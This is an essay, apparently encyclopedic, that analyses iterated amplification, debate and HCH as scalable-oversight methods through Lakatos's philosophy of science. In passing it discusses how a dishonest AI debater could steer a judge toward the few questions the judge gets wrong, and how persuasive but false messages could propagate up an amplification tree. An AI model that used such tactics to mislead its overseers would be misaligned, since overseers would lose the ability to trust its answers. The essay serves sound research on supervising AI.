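# Iterated amplification and debate as a Lakatosian research programme

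## Lakatos's research programmes and the problem of supervising superhuman AI

Iterated amplification and debate are two proposals for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people who train them. Both date from the second half of the 2010s, and the computer scientist Paul Christiano helped develop both. Researchers have since rewritten the rules several times, proved theorems about idealised versions, found ways to cheat in some versions, and run experiments with human and machine judges. Whether "debate works" therefore depends on the version. One version may fail where its successor works, and the successor may work because of an assumption that nobody can meet in practice.

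Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, developed a way to appraise research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share some central claims and a way of developing them. Amplification and debate can be read as one such programme, whose central claim is that people can supervise very capable systems by judging small steps. Nobody appears to have published this reconstruction, so any decision about which claims are central and which are replaceable is an interpretation that needs an argument from the original papers. Lakatos also developed his criteria mainly for physics, and they may not suit protocols and theorems.

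### Hard core, protective belt and the two heuristics

Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation do not, on their own, tell an astronomer what will be in the sky tonight. A prediction also needs assumptions about the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies involved, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out, and it needs a theory of how telescopes work. Write C for the laws, A for all the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation. The argument from a failed prediction then runs:

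- If C and A are both true, then O.
- O did not happen.
- Therefore C and A are not both true.

Only the conjunction is refuted, so at least one part of it is false. Logic does not determine which, and the astronomer can keep C and change A. The philosopher Karl Popper, whose work Lakatos set out to improve, had asked scientists to state in advance which observation would make them give up a theory. Lakatos thought that good scientists rarely do this and often should not.

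In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) distinguishes a programme's hard core from its protective belt. The hard core is the set of central claims that people working in the programme agree not to give up when a prediction fails. For Newtonians, it is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The protective belt is the set of auxiliary assumptions that connect the core to results, and researchers change these when something goes wrong. The negative heuristic is the rule that failures count against the belt and never against the core.

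He illustrated the rule with an invented story. A planet strays slightly from its predicted orbit. The Newtonian proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on it, calculates where that planet must be, and asks for a bigger telescope. If the telescope finds nothing, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, and sends a satellite to detect the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud either, he suspects the theory behind the satellite's instruments. He never changes C. Lakatos counted this as respectable science because each new proposal added a claim about the world that someone could check.

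In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed the irregular motion of Uranus to an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet to explain why Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, drifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. That planet does not exist. Astronomers nevertheless kept Newton's theory for decades despite the anomaly, until Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure in 1915. Lakatos thought they were right to keep it because, even if Mercury's orbit refuted Newton's theory, they had no reason to reject it until they had Einstein's.

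Besides keeping its core, a programme needs guidance on how to develop and repair the belt, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic. His example is the order in which Newton worked. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun. His own third law forbids a fixed sun, so he let both bodies revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, at first without any forces between them, and replaced the points with balls. By Lakatos's account, the mathematics of this last step delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. Newton began to look anxiously at the data only after he had worked on spinning balls and forces between planets. Observation had prompted none of the early changes. He knew that his first models were false and, more or less, what would replace them.

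Theoretical work on AI supervision often starts by assuming a judge who never errs or debaters with unlimited computing power. By Lakatos's standard, a research programme may start from a blatantly false model, and should be judged by whether its users have a plan for replacing that model and carry out the plan.

### Progress, degeneration and ad hoc change

Tenacity of this sort could protect any doctrine, so Lakatos needed a test to distinguish progressive programmes from degenerating ones. A change is theoretically progressive if the new theory has more empirical content than the one it replaces, meaning that it rules out observations the old theory allowed and so predicts something new. The change is empirically progressive if some of those new predictions come true. Lakatos required new content at every step but confirmation only occasionally. A programme is progressive if it meets both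 demands and degenerating if it does not.

Lakatos's main example was Halley's comet. In his 1973 BBC radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (transcript from the LSE), he said that in Newton's day many people took comets for divine warnings, while a little-known theory of Kepler's described them as moving in straight lines. Under Newton's theory, some comets could have closed, elliptical orbits. Edmond Halley used the theory to calculate that one comet would return, and it did, after he and Newton had died.

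Lakatos embellished the story somewhat. He gave the interval as seventy-two years and said Halley calculated the return to the minute from a short stretch of the comet's path. Halley also relied on records of similar comets in 1531 and 1607. The comet he saw in 1682 reappeared at the end of 1758, about seventy-six years later, and his forecast was accurate to within months. The example still holds, because Newton's theory gave Halley grounds for treating the three comets as one body on one closed orbit.

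Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, which he had once served as a Stalinist official. In such a programme, according to the LSE transcript, theorists devise theories only to accommodate known facts. Marxists had predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialised society. Neither happened, and Marxists explained the failures only afterwards.

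Lakatos's criteria do not yield quick verdicts. A new programme may need decades before its predictions start to come true, and Lakatos thought it honest to keep working in a degenerating one as long as its record of successes and failures stays public. A rival displaces a programme by progressively explaining more, but even then the displaced programme may come back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such comeback. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that scores had risen steeply between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

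A programme can also go wrong gradually, through individual repairs. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, a posthumous collection of his papers, Lakatos (1978) distinguished and numbered three ways in which a change can be ad hoc.

- **Ad hoc₁**: the change adds no new empirical content. An earlier joke of his shows the type: someone defends Newton by announcing that "all bodies are Newtonian except for seventeen anomalous ones". The exceptions vanish from the list of problems and nobody learns anything.
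- **Ad hoc₂**: the change adds new content, but none of it is ever confirmed. Lakatos's example is the hypothesis of Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald that bodies shrink in the direction of their motion, which they put forward to explain why physicists could not detect the earth's movement through the ether.
- **Ad hoc₃**: the change adds content, and some of it may even prove true, but it does not follow from the programme's positive heuristic. Max Planck's first correction to the formula for the radiation of hot bodies, in 1900, belongs here. Planck himself found it arbitrary, and Lakatos took his discontent for a sound judgment about a patch.

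The last type is the easiest to overlook in engineering. A repair to a training method may work in an experiment without relying on the idea the method was supposed to vindicate. The repair is then useful to engineers, but its success is weak evidence for the programme's core.

Applying these tests to a piece of history requires what Lakatos called a rational reconstruction, an account of the research as a series of reasoned responses to its problems. He assigned whatever could not be explained this way to external history. No theory of rationality, he wrote, will explain why Mendelian genetics disappeared in Soviet Russia, for example. The method earned him a bad name among historians, mostly because he suggested that the actual course of events could go into the footnotes. Schindler defends him on this point in *Beyond footnotes*, arguing that Lakatos wanted a methodology to make as many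 historical facts as possible rationally explicable but did not claim it could explain all of them. A reconstruction can still credit people with reasons they did not have, so each supposed response should be checked against what its proposers wrote at the time.

### Training on human ratings and where it stops working

Companies that build large language models train them partly on human ratings. In the usual procedure a model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a further system that gives every answer a score r, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

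1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead for A means raters should choose it about 88 per cent of the time. Finally, the engineers adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Raters' random errors do limited harm here because they tend to average out over many comparisons, but shared errors remain. If raters reliably prefer a confident proof with a hidden mistake to an admission of failure, the reward model will score the faulty proof higher, and training will push the system towards more proofs like it. The procedure works only as far as raters can tell good work from bad, and collecting more ratings of the same kind does not extend that limit.

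Reviewers can reach that limit quickly even in mathematics. An AI system might produce 700 manuscripts, each claiming to prove a new theorem. Many might include proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every inference mechanically. For those, a reviewer mainly has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the text. The others need a specialist to follow the argument, because a quick reading can miss an error in an informal proof. If one specialist needed a week for each manuscript, reading all 700 would take more than thirteen years. Mathematics is a favourable field because formal checking exists there. Nobody has an equivalent of Lean for a plan to reorganise a hospital or an assessment of a country's cyber defences.

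Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot evaluate unaided. One such method is amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and delegating them to copies of an AI system. Developers then train a faster system to reproduce the resulting answers, a step called distillation, and repeat the cycle with the new system as the assistant.

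In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and training rewards them according to a judge's verdict. Proponents hope that a judge can settle a dispute over one small point even without being able to answer the whole question.

### Complexity classes and the human-judgment oracle

Theorists use complexity classes to describe which problems a judge could decide with such help. These classes group problems by how the work of solving or checking them grows with their size. The four relevant classes can all be illustrated with a seating plan, in which a host has 60 guests and a list of the pairs who refuse to share a table.

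With two tables the task is easy. The host seats one guest, sends everyone who quarrels with that guest to the other table, sends their enemies to the first table, and so on. If some guests are still unseated when this chain ends, the host starts again with one of them. Either everyone gets a seat or two enemies end up at the same table. The number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of guests, and the problems a computer can solve within such a limit form the class P (polynomial time).

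Nobody knows a method for three tables that is fast in every case, and 60 guests can be arranged in about 4 × 10²⁸ ways. But if somebody hands the host a finished plan, the host can check it by going through the list of quarrels once. NP is the class of problems for which a correct "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly.

Suppose the seating problem becomes a game in which two hosts take turns placing the guests in a fixed order. The first host wants everyone seated, and the second wants a dead end. A complete winning strategy for the first host must include a reply to every move the second could make, which may mean some 2 × 10¹⁴ sequences of moves, so the strategy no longer serves as a short proof. A computer can still work out whether the first host can force a win using little memory, because it can follow one line of play to the end, erase it, and follow the next. PSPACE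 is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and no separate limit on time.

The example for NEXP again has three tables and no game, but there are now 2¹⁰⁰ numbered guests, and a short formula replaces the list of quarrels. Given any two guest numbers, the formula determines whether that pair quarrels. The problem still fits on a page, but a seating plan would have about 10³⁰ entries. A correct "yes" in NEXP has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check.

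Each class contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP is strictly larger than NP, but not that P differs from NP or even from PSPACE. In theoretical work on supervision, the unaided judge usually has polynomial time, and researchers prove which larger class of problems the judge could settle with help from more powerful systems. These theorems concern the worst case as problems grow, so they guarantee nothing about a particular contract that a lawyer has one afternoon to review.

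The seating problem is also convenient because the list of quarrels fixes what counts as a correct answer. But whether an essay is well argued, or a piece of advice kind, depends on human judgment, which nobody has formally defined. Theorists therefore use an oracle, a device from the theory of computation. The human-judgment oracle is a box that stands in for the human judge and answers any question put to it. The mathematics does not depend on how the box arrives at its answers. Theorists count how many questions a procedure requires, because every question stands for a person's time.

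An oracle that can say which of two essays is better is enough to rank 1,000 of them. A standard sorting method needs fewer than 9,000 comparisons, and nobody has to consider more than two essays at once. Checking someone else's ranking takes 999 comparisons, one for each pair of neighbours. If a critic can point to a pair in the wrong order, one comparison confirms the mistake.

These numbers depend on the box being consistent. Real readers get tired, change their minds, and sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A theorem about a consistent box applies to them only to the extent that they avoid such inconsistencies.

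## The hard core: human judgments on small steps are enough

A large task such as ranking 1,000 essays can break into small comparisons whose verdicts fit back together. In 2018 Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, proposed supervising very capable AI systems in much the same way. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described debate. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described iterated amplification. Neither group set out its assumptions as a list, but both arguments depend on the same four premises:

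1. **Judgment.** People judge small steps reliably enough. A step is a question that a person can settle without seeing the whole problem.
2. **Decomposition.** A tree of sub-questions or arguments connects every question that needs oversight to such steps.
3. **Search.** AI systems trained on these judgments will supply the tree or search it, so that nobody has to inspect it whole.
4. **Errors.** Mistakes about the steps do not add up to a wrong verdict on the question at the top.

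If all four premises hold, people can supervise a system on work they could never evaluate unaided. That conclusion no longer follows if any one of them fails. The rules of a particular debate, the choice of judges and the training method only specify how to apply the premises, so they belong to the protective belt. Other readers might divide the core from the belt differently.

The founders treated these premises as open to question. Irving and colleagues said that whether people judge well enough was an empirical question, and Christiano and colleagues left testing amplification on complex real tasks to later work. The premises can still form a hard core, because that depends on what researchers decide to protect. The remedies they propose when they expect trouble are evidence of that decision.

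### A code change drawn as a tree

Suppose an AI system proposes a change of 12,000 lines to the software that a hospital uses for appointments, and the hospital has to decide whether to install it. No single reviewer can keep that much code in mind. Part of a tree for the question might look like this:

```
Is the change safe to install?
├─ Does it do what its description promises?
├─ Can it lose or corrupt appointments?
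│   ├─ Which changed functions write to the database?
│   └─ If one fails halfway, does the database undo the partial entry?
└─ Can an outsider use it to break in?
    ├─ Which text typed by outsiders reaches the changed code?
    └─ Does the program check all such text before using it?
        └─ Does line 212 paste text from the search box
           into a database command unchecked?
```

The last question is a leaf. Text that a program pastes into a database command can itself contain commands, so if line 212 has this fault, an outsider could type one into the search box and get a list of every patient. Someone who reads code can answer the question from only line 212 and a few lines around it. Other leaves require a value judgment, such as whether a two-minute outage every month is acceptable. If every question had ten sub-questions and the tree went down four levels, it would have 10,000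 leaves, and a reviewer spending two minutes on each would need more than 330 hours.

In amplification, a person answers the top question by putting the three sub-questions to copies of an AI system and combining their answers into a verdict, without ever seeing line 212. The copies can answer because the system was trained from the bottom up. It first learns to imitate only answers that people can give unaided, such as whether line 212 has the fault. Once it does this well, a person can use its help to answer the question one level up, and the system learns to imitate that answer too. Each round of training uses a single level of splitting, so nobody has to lay out the whole tree. Christiano and colleagues add that the trained system may solve the problem in a completely different way from the people who split it.

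In a debate, one system defends the answer "safe" and the other attacks it. The attacker claims that an outsider can break in. The defender replies that the program checks all outside text. The attacker then points to the search box, and the defender insists that line 212 is fine. The judge reads line 212 and decides, although nobody has discussed the other 9,999 leaves. Irving and colleagues count the result as evidence about the whole tree if both debaters play well, since an attacker with a better case on another branch would have chosen that branch. They compare debate to Go, where an amateur cannot tell which opening move is best but can count the score once two strong players have finished. A debater who switches to another line of argument loses, because otherwise the debate would have to cover every branch.

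### The case for each premise in 2018

Irving and colleagues chose a hard case for the judgment premise, in which the judge does not understand the words. Two debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics new to the judge, and argue until a single inference remains. Without its vocabulary, the inference is that there is only one A, because A is the B of a C, there is only one C, and a C has only one B. A judge with some mathematical training can accept this without knowing what A, B and C are. Irving and colleagues also imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time, and argued that in theory such a judge can still be enough, just as an amateur can check a game of Go move by move.

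They expected these examples to leave readers uneasy. In case judges believe what they want to hear, they proposed majority votes, better instructions and training. These remedies change the judge or the conditions but keep the reliance on human judgment, the pattern Lakatos called the negative heuristic.

The amplification paper gives the fullest illustration of the decomposition premise. Christiano and colleagues consider how a person could decide which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The person could have copies of an AI system compare the designs' usefulness, cost and risk. Usefulness then splits into capacity, delays and the needs of particular groups of passengers, and cost into construction, maintenance and the effect on the landscape. Their key assumption is that a person who coordinates several copies does better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small.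 If ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one, the system can still learn from them.

This assumption is weaker than the decomposition premise. Suppose the first round of training improves the system by 10 per cent, and each later round by half as much as the one before. Every round helps, but together they add less than 22 per cent. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) aimed to specify goals "beyond human scale", which requires the improvements to continue until the system can handle the top-level question. The 2018 experiments do not show that they would. A hand-written algorithm split up puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network, and Christiano and colleagues said the results gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

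Irving and colleagues did not expect debate to answer everything. They wanted a debater to be able to say that a question is too hard, and to win by defending that claim. They thought admitting ignorance was acceptable, but that a successful lie could be disastrous. This exemption makes the premise more plausible, but the premise has content only if the debaters admit ignorance before anyone knows the right answer. Researchers who exempt a question only after their method has got it wrong are in the same position as in Lakatos's joke about the seventeen anomalous bodies.

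"AI safety via debate" bases the search premise on its central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater that trains against a copy of itself should learn that honesty wins. The authors were encouraged by programs that had become superhuman at Go and chess through self-play, but they knew of no theory that explains why such training should settle on the best strategy. They also described a possible failure in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies, so that one can then win by lying again. Amplification trains a system to imitate people who have help from earlier versions of that system, rather than to win. Its version of the premise is that the system will come to approximate an exponentially large team of such people.

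The error premise had the least support. On one puzzle, Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because a right answer at one level needs several right answers below it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which each trained system helps people evaluate the output of the next. The paper classes this as an instance of iterated amplification and leaves open whether one system's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in its successor. If someone could bound those mistakes, the argument for safety would resemble a proof by induction, with each trustworthy system helping to train the next.

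Errors cause a different problem in debate. The judge may rule on just one leaf, but the debaters choose which. Suppose the judge would get ten of the 10,000 leaves wrong. A reviewer who sampled leaves at random would hit one of the ten about once in 1,000 tries, whereas a dishonest debater will look for a path that leads to one. For the judge to be right "reliably enough", the errors therefore have to be out of a clever opponent's reach as well as rare. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly optimal debaters would be nearly honest, but admitted that this was "far from a solid argument".

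A wrong verdict can also be hard to notice. In the hospital example, a break-in would reveal it. But for a question such as which transit design is better, Christiano and colleagues point out that no outside measure of a good answer exists, and that the standard is implicit in how people split the question and combine the answers. If the result of the tree defines the right answer, the decomposition and error premises cannot fail, so they lose their empirical content. They can be tested only where a separate check exists, as it does for much of programming, mathematics and forecasting.

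### One programme or two

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and their paper compares the two at length.

| | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the sub-questions | A person, or a model that imitates one | The debaters |
| Who answers them | Independent copies with no stake in the main answer | A debater defending the main answer |
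| What the person decides | How to combine the sub-answers | Who won |
| Feedback in training | On each step | On the whole debate |
| Usual training method | Imitation of the answers | Reward for winning |

The strongest reason to treat amplification and debate as one programme is that small changes turn one into something very like the other. Part of an amplification system asks sub-questions, and if developers reward that part for exposing inconsistent answers, it becomes an opponent. If they train debaters on statements that people wrote, debate moves towards amplification. The two also correspond to different definitions of the complexity class PSPACE, as the problems that can be decided by a game of polynomial length (debate) or by a recursion of polynomial depth (amplification). Irving and colleagues also found that the two make similar assumptions about people. Debate assumes that,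 with a human judge, lying is harder than arguing against a lie, and the basic form of amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie.

However, amplification and debate can succeed and fail on different questions. For example, one edit to the hospital's software might remove a safety check from the search page because the database module repeats it. Another edit, thousands of lines away, might remove the check from the database module because the search page repeats it. Each edit is harmless by itself, but together they leave no check at all. With amplification, the reviewers find the fault only if somebody thinks to ask what else relies on the check. In a debate, an attacker that has noticed both edits can name them, and the judge can confirm each one in a minute. Irving and colleagues wrote that debate appears to have an advantage because it can work even when people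 could not find the right sub-questions.

Debates can also be much shorter. To find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing pairs, amplification needs about ten levels of questions. In a debate, one side names a destination and the other names a better one if it can.

The decomposition premise has a stronger and a weaker version. Basic amplification needs the stronger one, that people can break a question into a suitable tree of smaller questions. Debate needs only that such a tree exists and that AI systems can find the relevant branch. Both approaches need at least the weaker version, so it belongs in the shared core. Amplification and debate can then be read as two lines of work within one programme, and the claim that people can do the decomposition themselves belongs to amplification's part of the protective belt.

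Treating amplification and debate as one programme makes its core harder to refute. If people turn out to be poor at splitting up problems, that counts against amplification but leaves the shared core intact. Researchers who moved from amplification to debate for that reason would have changed the programme's protective belt, whereas if there were two programmes, they would have abandoned a failing one for its rival. Whether the change to the belt was progressive depends on what debate predicts that amplification did not.

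### Two weaker claims

Evidence for the core is easy to confuse with evidence for a weaker claim, that checking an answer is easier than producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* explicitly assumes the weaker claim and supports it with the common belief that P and NP differ. But the core also covers questions for which nobody knows a short proof, such as who wins the seating game between two hosts. And even when checking is easier, it can still be too hard for any one person, as may be the case with reviewing 12,000 lines of code.

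In safety work the claim is sometimes false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run it and see that it works, but it is far harder to establish that it has no side effects, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Christiano replied that a more capable overseer with access to a system's internal workings could detect such effects. He called this a hard problem to be solved in addition to amplification, so his reply protects the core by adding an assumption to the belt.

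The other modest claim is that AI assistance helps human evaluators. Suppose reviewers with an AI assistant find 30 per cent more faults in a piece of code than reviewers without one. This result would be useful, but it would be weak evidence for the core, because the reviewers may have read all the code themselves and used the assistant as an extra check. The core implies that the help remains sufficient when the code is a hundred times longer and people do only a tiny share of the work. To test that, a study would have to vary the difficulty of the task or the gap between the AI system and its evaluator.

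### Can small steps add up to deep understanding?

The dispute over the decomposition premise began in earnest in 2018, when Yudkowsky challenged what Christiano then called capability amplification. He started from John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person follows written rules to give fluent answers to Chinese messages without understanding any Chinese. Yudkowsky applied this to values, arguing that if a large system of people understands something that no individual in it understands, their good intentions have no influence over what the system does with that understanding.

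Yudkowsky's test case was a relay of workers who have one day each. They arrive knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus. They could manipulate symbols as steps in a larger program that does the inventing, but then none of them could tell whether the invention served good or evil, even if each was free to refuse an instruction.

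Christiano answered that a system becomes dangerous when some specific process inside it searches for ways to achieve the wrong thing. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that make them more capable without creating one, and repeat. He said he had never argued that a whole is safe because its parts are. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a dangerous search together, and that amplification would fail if they did.

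This reply shifts the disagreement to whether there are enough ways of combining agents that add capability without dangerous search. Christiano needs there to be enough, and in 2018 he could not yet show that there are. The debate paper helps in part, because the judge can accept the inference about A, B and C without understanding the subject. This suggests that local checks can suffice where people can handle a concept by fixed rules. Irving and colleagues conceded, however, that human reasoning routinely relies on complex concepts that nobody can formalise, and that debates about these will be difficult. The premise is most credible for proofs and much less credible for judgments about strategy or character. It is also unclear how anyone could delegate an insight that people reach without knowing how.

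Yudkowsky also asked what would keep the improvement on course. AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano had offered as a model, learned from a search whose results could be checked against the rules of the game. Without such rules, a network that trains on its own extended thinking can judge its progress only by its own evaluations. Christiano and colleagues also note in their paper that amplification, unlike the training of game-playing programs, has no external objective. Christiano answered Yudkowsky that people would eventually arrive at good enough answers, even if each had little time. This restates the decomposition premise and gives no independent reason to believe it. He accepted most of the difficulties as real, attributed the dispute to different expectations about how far intellectual work can be divided, and wanted to settle it with experiments on concrete tasks.

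By 2022 there was a little evidence. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to break reasoning into parts, had run a relay in which each participant worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for a few minutes and left notes for the next. According to a participant's account retold by John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, people spent their turns trying to catch up, repeated one another's work and made little cumulative progress, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

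Wentworth thought anybody who had worked in a company would have predicted this. He wrote that most office workers are honestly trying to help, and firms still divide intellectual work badly because coordination is scarce. For example, when a business owner and a lawyer draft a contract together, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would expect an owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a better one. He granted that markets and production lines divide many tasks well. But a method for supervising AI in general has to divide every sub-problem it encounters, and a single one that can't be divided can spoil the result. He labelled the piece a deliberately uncharitable rant and said his considered view was kinder.

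Christiano and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. They noted that organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of an AI system should cooperate more easily than employees because the copies have no careers or conflicting preferences to manage. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had his own doubts about amplification, similarly replied to Wentworth that economists usually attribute firms' inefficiencies to people's differing interests, which a tree of identical copies would largely lack. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who all wanted the same thing.

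He also described a danger that requires no bad intentions. In a huge tree, some copies will return messages that are persuasive but wrong, such as an urgent warning for whoever asked the original question. Other copies pass the most persuasive messages upwards until they reach the top. This is an objection to the error premise, because mistakes selected for persuasiveness would not be random and would not cancel out.

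The relay is weaker evidence than Wentworth took it to be. Before anyone played, Rohin Shah, a third researcher in the exchange, had predicted that very short turns would fail on hard puzzles, and he thought half-hour turns would have had a much better chance. He also pointed out that developers could work out an elaborate protocol once and reuse it for every copy, whereas a company has to teach its procedures to each new employee. The relay tested untrained people with very little time, and it tested the stronger version of the premise, in which people split up the task themselves. It counts against basic amplification more than against debate.

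In either case, Wentworth is right that a premise about every question that needs oversight is false if even one such question has no usable tree. Allowing "I don't know" as an answer weakens this objection, but supporters then have to say how many important questions they expect to go unanswered, and in 2018 none of them could.

### What giving up the core would look like

Researchers can change much of the programme without changing its core. They can rewrite the rules of debate, select better judges, or restrict a method in advance to certain subjects. They can even replace most human judges with a model that predicts human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested to save time, because the model still has to match the verdicts humans give.

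The core also survives when one of its founders turns to other work. Wentworth reported in 2022 that Christiano had largely gone back to more foundational research, as he had told Wentworth three years earlier he would if Ought's experiments failed. Lakatos judged a programme by the theories its members produce, and others could continue this one.

Giving up the core would mean training systems on hard questions without any way to get from those questions to steps that people can judge. One way to do this could be weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained weak models only on examples with human-level labels, then combined their outputs to supervise a stronger model on harder problems. They reported significant improvement on data both like and unlike the training data. No person judges any part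 of the harder answers, and the hope is that the stronger model will extend what it learned from easier cases. Someone who relied on this alone to supervise a superhuman system would have dropped the decomposition premise.

The border is not perfectly sharp, because amplification also depends on generalisation. Its trained system has to answer many questions that no person ever split up for it. But with amplification, a person who doubts the answer about the hospital's software can ask for the sub-answers, and then for the answers beneath those, until they reach a line of code they can read. A debate gives its judge a similar route. If the only support for an answer is that the model did well on easier questions, the person can only trust the model or wait to see whether somebody breaks in.

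## Amplification and the versions of HCH

People trained the amplified system level by level, so a person can question it the same way. Christiano and colleagues ran that training as a loop involving a person, H, and the current model, X.

1. H receives a question and thinks of a sub-question that would help. A copy of X answers it. H does this a fixed number of times and then writes an answer.
2. Another model, H′, learns from records of these sessions to predict which sub-questions H asks and how H combines the replies.
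3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X trains on the resulting questions and answers, and the improved X answers the sub-questions from then on.

All four steps run at the same time; the first three are amplification and the fourth is distillation. H′ does most of the work that H would otherwise do. In the 2018 experiments, ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification called H, which was a hand-written algorithm, between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, but used about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training.

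One of the puzzles shows how X improves. A rule sends each of 64 numbers to another number, and the task is to find where a given number ends up after, for example, 40 applications of the rule. H can look up one application. For 40, H asks X where the number is after 20, and then where that result is after 20 more. At first X answers at random, so H can only manage two or three applications alone. X learns to copy those answers, and with X's help H can then manage up to seven applications. As X learns each new set of answers, H's limit rises to 15, then 31, then 63. X is always slightly less accurate than H working with copies of X, because X learns by imitating that combination.

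The result will be aligned, meaning that it tries to do what H wants, only if amplification and distillation both preserve H's aims. During amplification, a team of well-meaning helpers must not start to pursue an aim that none of them has. During distillation, X must learn the team's aims as well as its usual answers. X trains on ordinary questions, so even if it answers all of those as the team would, it may behave differently in some extreme situation. Small risks also add up over repeated rounds, so if each round had a 1 per cent chance of spoiling the system's aims, those aims would survive 20 rounds about 82 per cent of the time.

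*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds a safeguard called intermittent oversight, in which a team made up of H and copies of the model examines the model itself whenever the training target changes. This only works if the team can understand a model as capable as its own members. Christiano tried to state that assumption precisely and called it universality.

### A tree of people

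If distillation lost nothing and the loop ran forever, every helper would answer exactly as H would with helpers of the same kind. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, defines this ideal. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano thought it the best precise definition then available of a person's "enlightened judgment".

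This tree has no bottom. If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, nobody does any work. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a remedy in which H decides how much of a budget each sub-question may use and pays for what it does use. If every person consulted costs one unit, the definition becomes:

- HCH(Q, 1) is H's answer to Q without help.
- HCH(Q, b) is H's answer to Q after H has put sub-questions Q₁, …, Qₖ to the tree and received HCH(Q₁, b₁), …, HCH(Qₖ, bₖ), where b₁ + … + bₖ is at most b − 1.

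A reader of Christiano's post asked what such a tree could do if it had ten levels and each person had one day and ten queries. It would contain about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work, although nobody would think for longer than a day. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass large objects around by reference, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader pointed out that a day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. Yudkowsky's relay of workers raises the same doubt.

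Without a budget, the definition may not determine a single set of answers. Suppose a message is so persuasive that anyone who receives it passes it on instead of answering. If every copy returns that message, each is behaving exactly as Hugh would, so the definition is satisfied. Christiano agreed that several solutions can exist when chains of questions never end, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones. A finite budget fixes the answers for a given H, because every chain ends with a person who has no helpers, but that person could still invent the persuasive message.

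The tree described so far is weak HCH. People exchange one question and one answer, and each message has to contain everything its reader needs. Ought pointed out that this fails even for sorting a list with a million entries, since nobody could hand the list to the first person. Strong HCH adds pointers, which are short labels for things too large to read, so H can ask a helper to sort the first half of a list without looking at it.

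A label can also stand for a helper partway through a conversation. H can then send that helper follow-up questions or refer another person to him. In Ought's version, each label keeps a saved state, so H can return to a helper as he was before the last message and ask something else. Software can easily be restored to an earlier state, but a real person would still remember the last message.

### What weak and strong HCH can decide

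The complexity results for HCH use two classes that did not come up in the seating problems, EXP and R. EXP contains the problems a computer can solve in exponential time. It includes all of PSPACE and lies within NEXP. R contains every problem that some program is guaranteed to solve, however long it takes.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* concluded that weak HCH accesses PSPACE and strong HCH accesses R. A follow-up in July 2020, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, raised the result for the weak version to EXP. The proofs in both posts have H simulate a computer program.

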